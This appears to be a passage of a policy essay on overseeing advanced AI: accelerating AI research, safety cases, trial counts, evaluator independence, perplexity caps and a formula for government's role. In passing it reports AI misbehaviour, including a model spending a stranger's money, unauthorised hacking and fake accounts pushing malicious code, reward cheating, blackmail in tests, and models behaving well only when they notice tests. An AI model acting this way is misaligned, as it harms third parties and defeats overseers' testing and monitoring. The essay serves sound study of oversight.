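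The commenter adds that nobody can isolate the fuzzy judgements and check only those. A model that writes a large program for an experiment makes dozens of small choices about how to structure the code, what to plot and which odd results to mention, and any of these choices could introduce an error. The commenter also expects bad judgements to become more common as models surpass human abilities. At present, models can learn from people who explain their own proofs and code. Once models are beyond human level, training would rely more on which answers people happen to prefer, which is a much less reliable signal.

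Leike proposes having models replicate their most interesting results many times. This would catch flukes but not a mistake that every copy makes. For example, if every copy relies on the same faulty lie detector, the replications will agree even if the result is wrong.

The objection has some decent replies. Human researchers also share blind spots, since they read the same papers and follow the same fashions, so the difference is one of degree. A developer could use other companies' models as reviewers, which should help, although those models have learned from much of the same human writing and may have picked up the same errors. Where a benchmark exists, its score doesn't depend on any reviewer's opinion, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults. They cite an argument that automated researchers are dangerous mainly on tasks where flawed human judgement lets errors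 through.

Leike would presumably answer that people can read the work, at least while the AI researcher is near human level. But there will be a lot to read. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation was already using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People could check samples of this work and examine the important conclusions closely, but they might easily miss a subtle error in an ordinary piece of code.

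Developers could measure how serious the problem is by planting known errors in research reports, giving the reports to several models, and counting how often two models miss the same error. If this happens no more often than chance would predict, the objection loses most of its force. If it happens much more often, ten AI reviewers may catch few more errors than one. The test would cover only errors that somebody had thought to plant, so the objection would remain strongest for new conceptual work.

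### How fast capability research is moving

Better checking takes time, and AI may be reducing the time available. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, generation after generation. Lehane says the fully autonomous form, in which AI independently drives each new generation, "is not happening today". Leike, who uses the term more loosely, thinks the process has begun and might leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence.

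The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and went through internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

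Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

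Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Still, the acceleration seems to have surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

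Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on both training compute and methods, and AI is mainly speeding up the methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

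Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces better AI. A year of faster progress is not enough to show that the acceleration will keep compounding. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this compounding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

OpenAI's figures are closer to researchers' daily work. For the September report, an AI classifier went through tasks that researchers gave to agents, estimated how long each would have taken a person, and checked for evidence of success. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In a second report, on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type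 of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

The September analysis left out every task whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which probably removed many of the fuzzy ones. Researchers also may not delegate work they expect an agent to do badly. High-level planning was a minimal share of what agents produced. So the doubling since March is strong evidence of progress on tasks with a visible result, but much weaker evidence about research judgement. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern", and hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

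### Whether safety research speeds up as much

Faster capability research would matter less if safety research accelerated equally. Suppose that, at the old pace, superintelligence and a method of aligning it were both four years away. If AI makes both kinds of research three times as fast, both arrive after 16 months. If it makes capability research three times as fast but safety research only one and a half times as fast, superintelligence arrives after 16 months and the method after 32.

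There is a good case that alignment and capabilities research will accelerate together, because both need people to write code, run experiments and find out why a training run went wrong. An agent that does this for one team can do it for the other. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to work on both.

But the work AI can't do limits how much it can speed up research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers work from how much code they produce. In the discussion of his estimate, a reader pointed out that if researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every project still needs that work, even instant coding can only double their output. If AI could do 90% of the work instantly, output could rise tenfold. Capability research is easier to score, so AI can probably take over more of it.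 Safety research depends more on judgements such as whether a method will keep working on smarter models, which frmsaul lists among the problems that are hard to score.

Companies can also choose to put more effort into automating capability research than safety research. frmsaul argues that the laboratories are doing this, and that safety researchers need to build more benchmarks of their own if AI is to improve as quickly at safety work. More benchmarks would help with anything people can measure, but they would also reward models for doing well on the benchmark itself, and somebody would still have to decide what was worth measuring.

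OpenAI says that it "cannot assume" progress on alignment and safety will keep pace, and no company has published figures that would settle whether it will. METR planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does propose regularly publishing how the company allocates its computing power, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its agents. Those figures would show how much effort goes into safety, but not how much progress that effort produces.

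Even if AI sped up alignment and capability research equally, the result would not be entirely safe, because some faults would take just as long to discover. Developers learn about many faults only when people use a model or someone outside the company complains. OpenAI took more than two months to discover that a model had spent money from a stranger's wallet. If research moved twice as fast, a two-month delay would allow four months' worth of progress at the old pace before anyone started on a fix. Slowing capability research would leave more time to find such faults.

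## What an outside inspector can check

A company that had found and fixed such faults would still have to convince an outsider that they were gone. A government inspector has to decide whether the company may keep training a particular model, use it or sell it.

A restaurant health inspector, by comparison, has a thermometer, a right of entry, and a rule about how cold the fridge must be. Microbiologists made that rule possible by finding the temperatures at which bacteria multiply. Without their work, she could still walk in and read the thermometer, but she would not know which readings were unsafe.

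### What an inspection requires

An inspector of AI systems needs much the same things:

- *A measure of capability.* A model that can barely write a working program needs fewer precautions than one that can break into a bank.
- *A test of the safeguards.* The inspector has to find out whether the model's training, the monitors and the barriers around it would hold if the model worked against them.
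- *Access.* She has to see the model the company really runs, and the records of what it has done.
- *A standard for passing.* Some results have to count as a fail.

A law that requires audits can give inspectors access to an AI system, and a legislature can decide how much risk the public should bear. But only technical research can establish what inspectors should measure and how to test for it. The legislature's limit on risk also depends on that research, because a rule that allows a one-in-a-million risk is useless if no test can distinguish it from a one-in-a-hundred risk.

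Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science does not yet support the talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could disprove. They publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on them. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a more powerful system would try to escape human control.

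### Safety cases

No universal test of safety can exist, so an inspector has to judge an argument about the specific model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is safe in a given use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs have long written them. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each, so a critic can challenge one step without disputing the whole argument.

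The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that the faults it knows about should do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed a severe fault affecting all of a model's behaviour. It deals separately with faults that appear only in certain situations. It then argues that monitoring, isolated environments and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model had such faults. The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right dangers and that there is little risk of someone deliberately engineering a fault.

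Some of these claims back each other up, because the barriers might hold even if a model has a hidden fault. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 5% chance of a hidden fault affecting everything the model does, and a 30% chance that the barriers would fail against a model with that fault. She would put the risk from this route at 1.5%. These numbers are invented, and an inspector would have to choose her own because Anthropic words its claims in terms such as "somewhat unlikely". She would also have to base the second number on a model that has the fault, because barriers that have worked well against honest models may do much worse against one that is trying to get past them.

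Anthropic gives four reasons to think that no such fault has gone unnoticed: its experience with earlier models, its work with adversarially designed training processes, the way it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. Several of these could fail together. If Claude models had learned to behave well whenever they noticed a test, the new results and the older models' good record would both be weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may notice tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which might catch mistakes but is hardly independent.

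### Three million trials without a failure

Test results are the easiest part of a safety case to quantify. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, an inspector needs enough failure-free trials that a model with exactly that rate would pass them all only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − 0.000001)^*n* = 0.05 gives about three million trials. If one trial fails, she needs about 4.7 million in total. For any other small rate, the number of failure-free trials needed is about three divided by the rate.

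OpenAI ran more than 54,000 simulated tasks on GPT-6 Astra. Even if none had been flagged, the results would have shown only that failures occurred in fewer than about one in 18,000 tasks.

Three million trials is practical for short tasks, because ten thousand copies of a model doing one-hour trials around the clock would finish in less than two weeks. But the training that worried Hubinger most involves long projects, such as running a business for years, and if each trial takes a year, the same copies would need 300 years.

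Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has said that AI systems must become millions of times safer. A 10% risk of catastrophe made a million times smaller would be one in ten million. By the rule above, thirty million clean trials would show that. But trials measure how often a model fails at a task, while Russell is concerned with a global catastrophe, which nobody can test through repeated trials. The inspector would have to work out how often a failed task could lead to a catastrophe, and her answer would depend heavily on how people use the model. A model that handles a billion tasks a day and fails at one in a million fails a thousand times a day, though most of those failures might be trivial.

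Engineers in other fields can defend very low estimates of risk with relatively few trials by combining safeguards. If a valve and its backup each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. A few thousand trials of each can support that estimate. The independence of AI safeguards is doubtful, because two monitors that read the same written reasoning can be wrong for the same reason.

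The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, the model's unauthorised actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so customers would not see a failure rate of 21%. An inspector should still want to know about these failures, which an average over millions of ordinary tasks could easily hide.

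The riskiest assumption is that a model behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in about 41% of Astra's samples. If a model noticed 41% of tests at random and always behaved well when it did, the inspector could learn only from the other 59%. She would need about 5.1 million trials instead of three million, which would be expensive but possible. But a model is unlikely to notice tests at random. A staged emergency looks more like a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet does, so the model might recognise most of the tests that matter. If it recognised all of them, no number of trials would be enough.

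Even a government body with good access may not be able to tell whether a model is behaving well because it has noticed it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have noticed the tests. An inspector who approved them on their scores alone would be assuming that better training was the reason.

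### What METR could confirm

METR has come closer than most to doing an inspector's job at an AI company. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe. They published the argument with a METR review and called it practice for possible future obligations. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents the companies use internally.

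METR's review of the August report appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its argument was coherent, but could not examine the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but did not alter its conclusions.

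Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

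An inspector who approves a model mainly because it is too weak to do much harm learns very little about whether a more capable version would be safe. Such a model needs a new assessment whenever its abilities grow, and Anthropic's models are improving fast.

Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of its report. METR's reviewers saw these examples and came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

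METR found more to criticise when it had more access. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive other internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research, and it thought the August report had understated how much progress was accelerating.

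A regulator deciding before a model is released would also lack some of the evidence METR has relied on. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". The reviewers knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected there was more. They said they would have been less confident in their conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Waiting for such a record is reasonable when early failures are small, but it is a poor way to approve a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

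### Whether the evaluators are independent

In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic plans to accept evaluators from several organisations and let them see roughly what its own risk teams see.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

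METR's later reviews are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic, since METR called the company's argument "far from adequate". The ties may also be partly why METR gets so much access, but that would not make them harmless, because an evaluator can be sincerely critical and still give its friends the benefit of the doubt.

Gyges is more convincing about authority. When Anthropic dropped METR's planned examination of its computing power, METR could not make the company continue. A bank supervisor has the legal power to demand the accounts, and the bank cannot end her inspection just because it has become inconvenient. Embedding METR at Anthropic would put its staff on site, like a bank supervisor, but without her legal powers.

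Inspectors also depend on employees who can tell them where to look. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals were discouraging open disagreement on safety.

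Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what they had permission to share. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, and evaluators need employees who will speak frankly. At present the company decides both what employees may share and whether they have broken its rules. A law could instead list what staff may tell an authorised inspector and protect those who keep to the list. A company could still dismiss an employee who passed secrets to anyone else.

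### Perplexity as a shared limit

OpenAI's 30 November proposal for shared limits on superintelligence depends on a way to measure capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

Greene (2026) explains the arithmetic in *Compression and Intelligence*. A model's surprise at the next word is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it gave that word. Suppose it gave the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, which average 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, or 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for an average surprise of 1.25 bits and a perplexity of about 2.4. Real models predict pieces of words, called tokens, and developers average over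 far more text. They usually report the average surprise, which they call loss or log-perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues for using log-perplexity to measure a model's intelligence. Constantin quotes the company calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge body of data, and that other techniques mostly harness what it learned there. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. The measure has also outlasted many benchmarks that are now too easy for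 models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that this would include better tools for watching models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers would also agree on ways to test models and check one another's safety claims. OpenAI gave up some commercial secrecy by publishing its scores, which is some evidence of its sincerity.

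Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most obvious is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, gives Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

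| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, which should make it the most capable, but it scores below both o1 and o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity although they came out almost three years apart. A perplexity cap set slightly below GPT-4's figure in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

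Kaplan also objects that developers could shift the capped figure by changing how they train a model or format the test, and that a cap would give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The incidents of 2026 support this last concern, since both companies suspect that rewarding models for cheating during reinforcement learning helped cause them.

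Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He fitted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. He is not sure it would hold, particularly once a cap had pushed everyone toward other methods. Halving the speed would still be a large effect for such a simple rule.

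A cap would also need inspectors. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z in the test a probability of zero, so its surprise, and therefore its perplexity, is infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but she would have to read the training programs and data to catch subtler ones, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they think a number is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, and that developers could improve the rule as they found its weaknesses.

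Companies are difficult to compare for now because each measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable. A third party could solve much of that by testing every model on the same private text. Choosing where to put the limit is harder. OpenAI wants to restrict how capable AI becomes relative to people, but language models already predict text better than people do, so human perplexity can't show when a model becomes too capable for people to supervise. OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but an inspector would need a reliable test of monitoring, which does not yet exist.

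Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring the ability to evade monitoring would be the most useful to an inspector, because it affects how far she can trust her other results. It may also be the hardest to measure, since a model that was very good at evasion might hide that ability too. Kaplan accepts that the evidence is preliminary and that a solid science of alignment does not yet exist.

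### Overseeing experts who know more

Inspectors usually know less than the people they inspect. Members of parliament could not set interest rates as well as the central bank they oversee, and a drug regulator does not need to be able to invent the drugs she approves. If governments can oversee experts without matching their knowledge, perhaps they can oversee a superintelligence in the same way.

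Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that people can oversee a more capable agent only while the gap in ability is bounded. A legislature can delegate power to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, assess its performance and take the power back. A superintelligence would understand the legislature far better than the legislature understood it, and could end up managing the legislature instead. Rost is discussing a superintelligence with limited but binding authority over people, which differs from a company selling a model under a regulator's supervision.

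Rost applies six tests to the agent: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct it or shut it down, whether they can contest its power, whether its authority stays within its proper scope, and whether the arrangement holds up under stress. He finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might fix the problems of scope and resilience. But citizens could not follow the reasons for the agent's decisions, which many theories of legitimacy require. They would also be permanently exposed to a power they could not effectively contest, even if it never harmed them. Rost thinks these last two problems call for new political theory. He also finds that checks which normally work separately would weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to see what the agent is doing.

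His argument does not show that governments cannot regulate AI companies. The engineers at Anthropic know more than a government inspector, but they are people she can question under oath, and rival experts can tell her when an answer makes no sense. A drug regulator relies on the same help, and also on trials. She can approve a drug whose mechanism nobody fully understands because she can see whether patients get better, and because a drug cannot detect that it is in a trial and act differently.

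The comparison gets weaker as AI does more of the development work. If AI designs the next model, tests it and writes its safety case, the company's engineers may be unable to explain the result either, and an inspector who questions them will learn only what they got from the AI. Rival experts may also rely on their own AI. The company would then have given its AI some of the authority Rost describes, without any government's agreement.

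Rost's test for shutting an AI down is the most useful part of his framework for an inspector. He requires that identifiable human institutions have the power to stop the AI, and that they be able to use that power with their own abilities. An inspector could order a company to switch off a model without understanding anything the model had written, as long as people still controlled the computers it ran on.

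## How the need for government changes with the odds of a technical solution

A government might have the power to switch an AI off but no say in how companies build one, or the reverse. Which power matters more depends on how likely researchers are to find a way to make superintelligence safe before anyone builds it. If they probably will, government's main job is to make sure every developer uses that method; otherwise, it is to stop developers from building superintelligence.

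### Four chances and a formula

A short calculation shows how the two jobs compare. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Count it as a failure if anyone builds a superintelligence without a safety method that works, and let four chances decide the outcome:

- *s* is the chance that researchers find a working method in time.
- *a* is the chance that, if they do, every developer able to build a superintelligence uses the method unprompted.
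- *e* is the chance that, if some developers would not, government makes them comply.
- *h* is the chance that, if there is no method in time, government stops anyone from building.

Failure can happen in two ways. A method might exist that some developer ignores and government fails to impose, or there might be no method and nobody stops the building. Both cannot happen at once, so the chance of failure is the sum of the two:

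*s*(1 − *a*)(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *h*)

We assume that *a* is 0.6. Each developer could be much more likely than that to use the method, because one careless developer is enough to cause a failure. If five developers could build a superintelligence and each independently had a 90% chance of using the method, the chance that all five would use it would be 0.9^5, or about 0.59.

Suppose *s* is 0.8. Without government, *e* and *h* are zero, and the chance of failure is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52. A government with an even chance of making the holdouts comply, and a one-in-ten chance of stopping superintelligence from being built if there is no method, lowers the chance of failure to 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. The table repeats the calculation for someone more optimistic and someone much more pessimistic.

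| Chance of a method in time (*s*) | Failure without government | Failure with government | Reduction from enforcement | Reduction from halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.235 | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

As a technical solution becomes more likely, the power to enforce becomes more valuable and the power to halt less valuable. Raising *e* by one percentage point lowers the chance of failure by *s*(1 − *a*) points, and raising *h* by one point lowers it by 1 − *s* points. The two effects are equal when *s* = 1/(2 − *a*), which is about 0.71 if *a* is 0.6. When *s* is higher, a small increase in the power to enforce lowers the chance of failure more than an equal increase in the power to halt.

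Even if the problem is almost certainly solvable, government may still be needed because companies may not use the solution. At *s* = 0.95 without government, developers who fail to use an existing method account for 0.38 of the 0.43 risk. An optimist who wants to do without government must therefore also believe that *a* is high, which is a claim about companies and has little to do with computer science.

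For the pessimist at *s* = 0.3, even perfect enforcement would leave the chance of failure at 0.63, because there would usually be no technical solution to enforce. If *h* were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the chance of failure would fall from 0.69 to 0.41. But stopping every capable developer would take far more than one country's law.

Counting every lapse as a failure may be too harsh. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He points to Kim Jong Un, whom he considers one of the most misaligned people who ever lived and who has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. Other states have so far contained Kim, and a world full of safe superintelligences might contain an unsafe one in the same way. If only half the lapses in the first term led to disaster, enforcement would be worth half as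 much. At *s* = 0.95, it would still be worth about 0.095, far more than the 0.005 from halting.

### Why the odds of a solution are not fixed

The formula treats *s* as beyond anyone's control, but governments can change it, mainly by giving researchers more time. With *e* at 0.5 and *h* at 0.1, the formula simplifies to 0.9 − 0.7*s*, so each increase of ten percentage points in *s* lowers the chance of failure by seven. If a slowdown raised *s* from 0.3 to 0.5, the chance of failure would fall from 0.69 to 0.55. This reduction of 0.14 is slightly larger than the one enforcement and halting together achieved for the pessimist.

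Some forecasters think effort would change the odds this much. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, has written that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with the political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety. Transformer quotes him calling risk "very elastic to how much people try". In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, from August 2026, he put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at about 35–40%.

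The two figures cannot be compared exactly because they come from different dates and describe slightly different disasters. The higher one also averages over every future Greenblatt considers possible, including some in which governments try hard, so his figure for a world without political will should be higher still.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with colleagues, sees a similar gap. He thinks alignment is probably solvable given enough time, but expects that researchers won't get that time. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, he says AIs are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if the United States and China agree to slow down together.

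Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the safety problem in a decade. But if they used the decade to build honest AI researchers as capable as humans, a billion copies, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could plausibly finish the job in a few years. So in his view a delay helps mainly by letting people reach that point safely, and a delay that nobody used for safety research would raise *s* much less.

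These are personal judgements by two people who know each other's work well. Greenblatt has called Kokotajlo's proposal at least the best plan anyone has written up, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. It is still a reason not to treat *s* as fixed, because both are pessimists and both think that human choices could cut the risk to less than a third of the level they fear.

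The research group EleutherAI has published a more detailed model that does not assign a single probability of success. It divides the AI labour that builds future AI into cooperative work, which makes the next generation easier to oversee, and uncooperative work, which makes it harder. Some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems, while monitoring catches and repairs part of the damage. On the group's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at around 25%, well above the 10% that the group treats as high risk. Either halving the accidental production or making detection and repair three to six times as effective would bring the share just under 10%.

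EleutherAI concludes that developers are investing far too little in safety. The group admits that its model is less rigorous than academic work, and the model assumes that all misbehaviour spreads to later systems, which is not true today. Its percentages therefore deserve little trust. The model's structure is more useful, because it has no single moment when people hand over control, and warning signs usually appear while the uncooperative share is still rising. A government that could respond quickly to those signs might change the outcome midway, which a formula with one fixed *s* cannot show.

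The value of *e* depends on what an inspector can check as well as on political will. If *e* is zero, the optimist's chance of failure returns to 0.425, and government has achieved almost nothing. Governments' record so far is also evidence about *e*.

Governments can also do harm. They might require a method that turns out to be inferior, or halt a careful project while a reckless one continues elsewhere. Safety rules that bind only some countries can give an advantage to the others. At *s* = 0.8, a government with the powers in the table would have to lower *s* below about 0.54 before failure became more likely than with no government. This leaves a fair amount of room for error, but the formula has no term for what officials might do with those powers.

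### Whether developers would use a method that works

The case for leaving adoption to the market starts with customers, who want AI that works. An AI agent that deletes a company's files or lies about its results is a bad product. As businesses trust AI with more important work, they should be willing to pay more for safety. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which mostly argues for more preparation, also assumes that people in a competitive market will prefer honest and reliable models, so competition will favour those traits. Supporters can add that companies made blackmail by AI models much rarer in tests without any law requiring it.

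Liability would strengthen a developer's incentive to take precautions, because the developer would have to pay for the damage its AI does even when the victim is not a customer. Liability might also suit a field in which the science is unsettled, because a court only has to establish what went wrong, while an inspector has to know in advance which precautions work.

If this is right, government adds little. With both *s* and *a* at 0.95, the chance of failure is about 0.10 without government and 0.07 with it. But with five independent developers, *a* reaches 0.95 only if each is about 99% likely to use the method. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi lists "market can handle alignment" among the main objections to Kokotajlo's plan. The wording is his own unsympathetic summary of an objection he thinks is wrong.

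Barak sees some truth in the idea that safety will take care of itself, but he objects that markets, institutions and technical work take time to adjust, while AI is changing very fast. Commercial aviation, where demand for safety is very strong, now has about one fatal accident per 16 million flights, but deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. At that pace, the millionfold improvement that Stuart Russell wants for AI would take 150 years. AI researchers can run experiments much faster than aircraft makers can, but they also have to deal with many more kinds of failure.

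Even when a safer method exists and costs little, people can be slow to adopt it. Programmers once used a procedure called MD5 to check that nobody had altered a file. Its weaknesses were known by 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004. Replacing it required no scientific breakthrough, but as Barak notes, many systems still used it as late as 2020.

Building an aligned superintelligence would probably take much more money, computing power or time than building an unaligned one. Kokotajlo compares alignment to the seat belts and airbags that make a safe car more expensive than an unsafe one, and thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the greatest possible speed. A company with a two-month lead over its rivals could perhaps spare the extra computing power, but it would lose its lead if alignment added three months.

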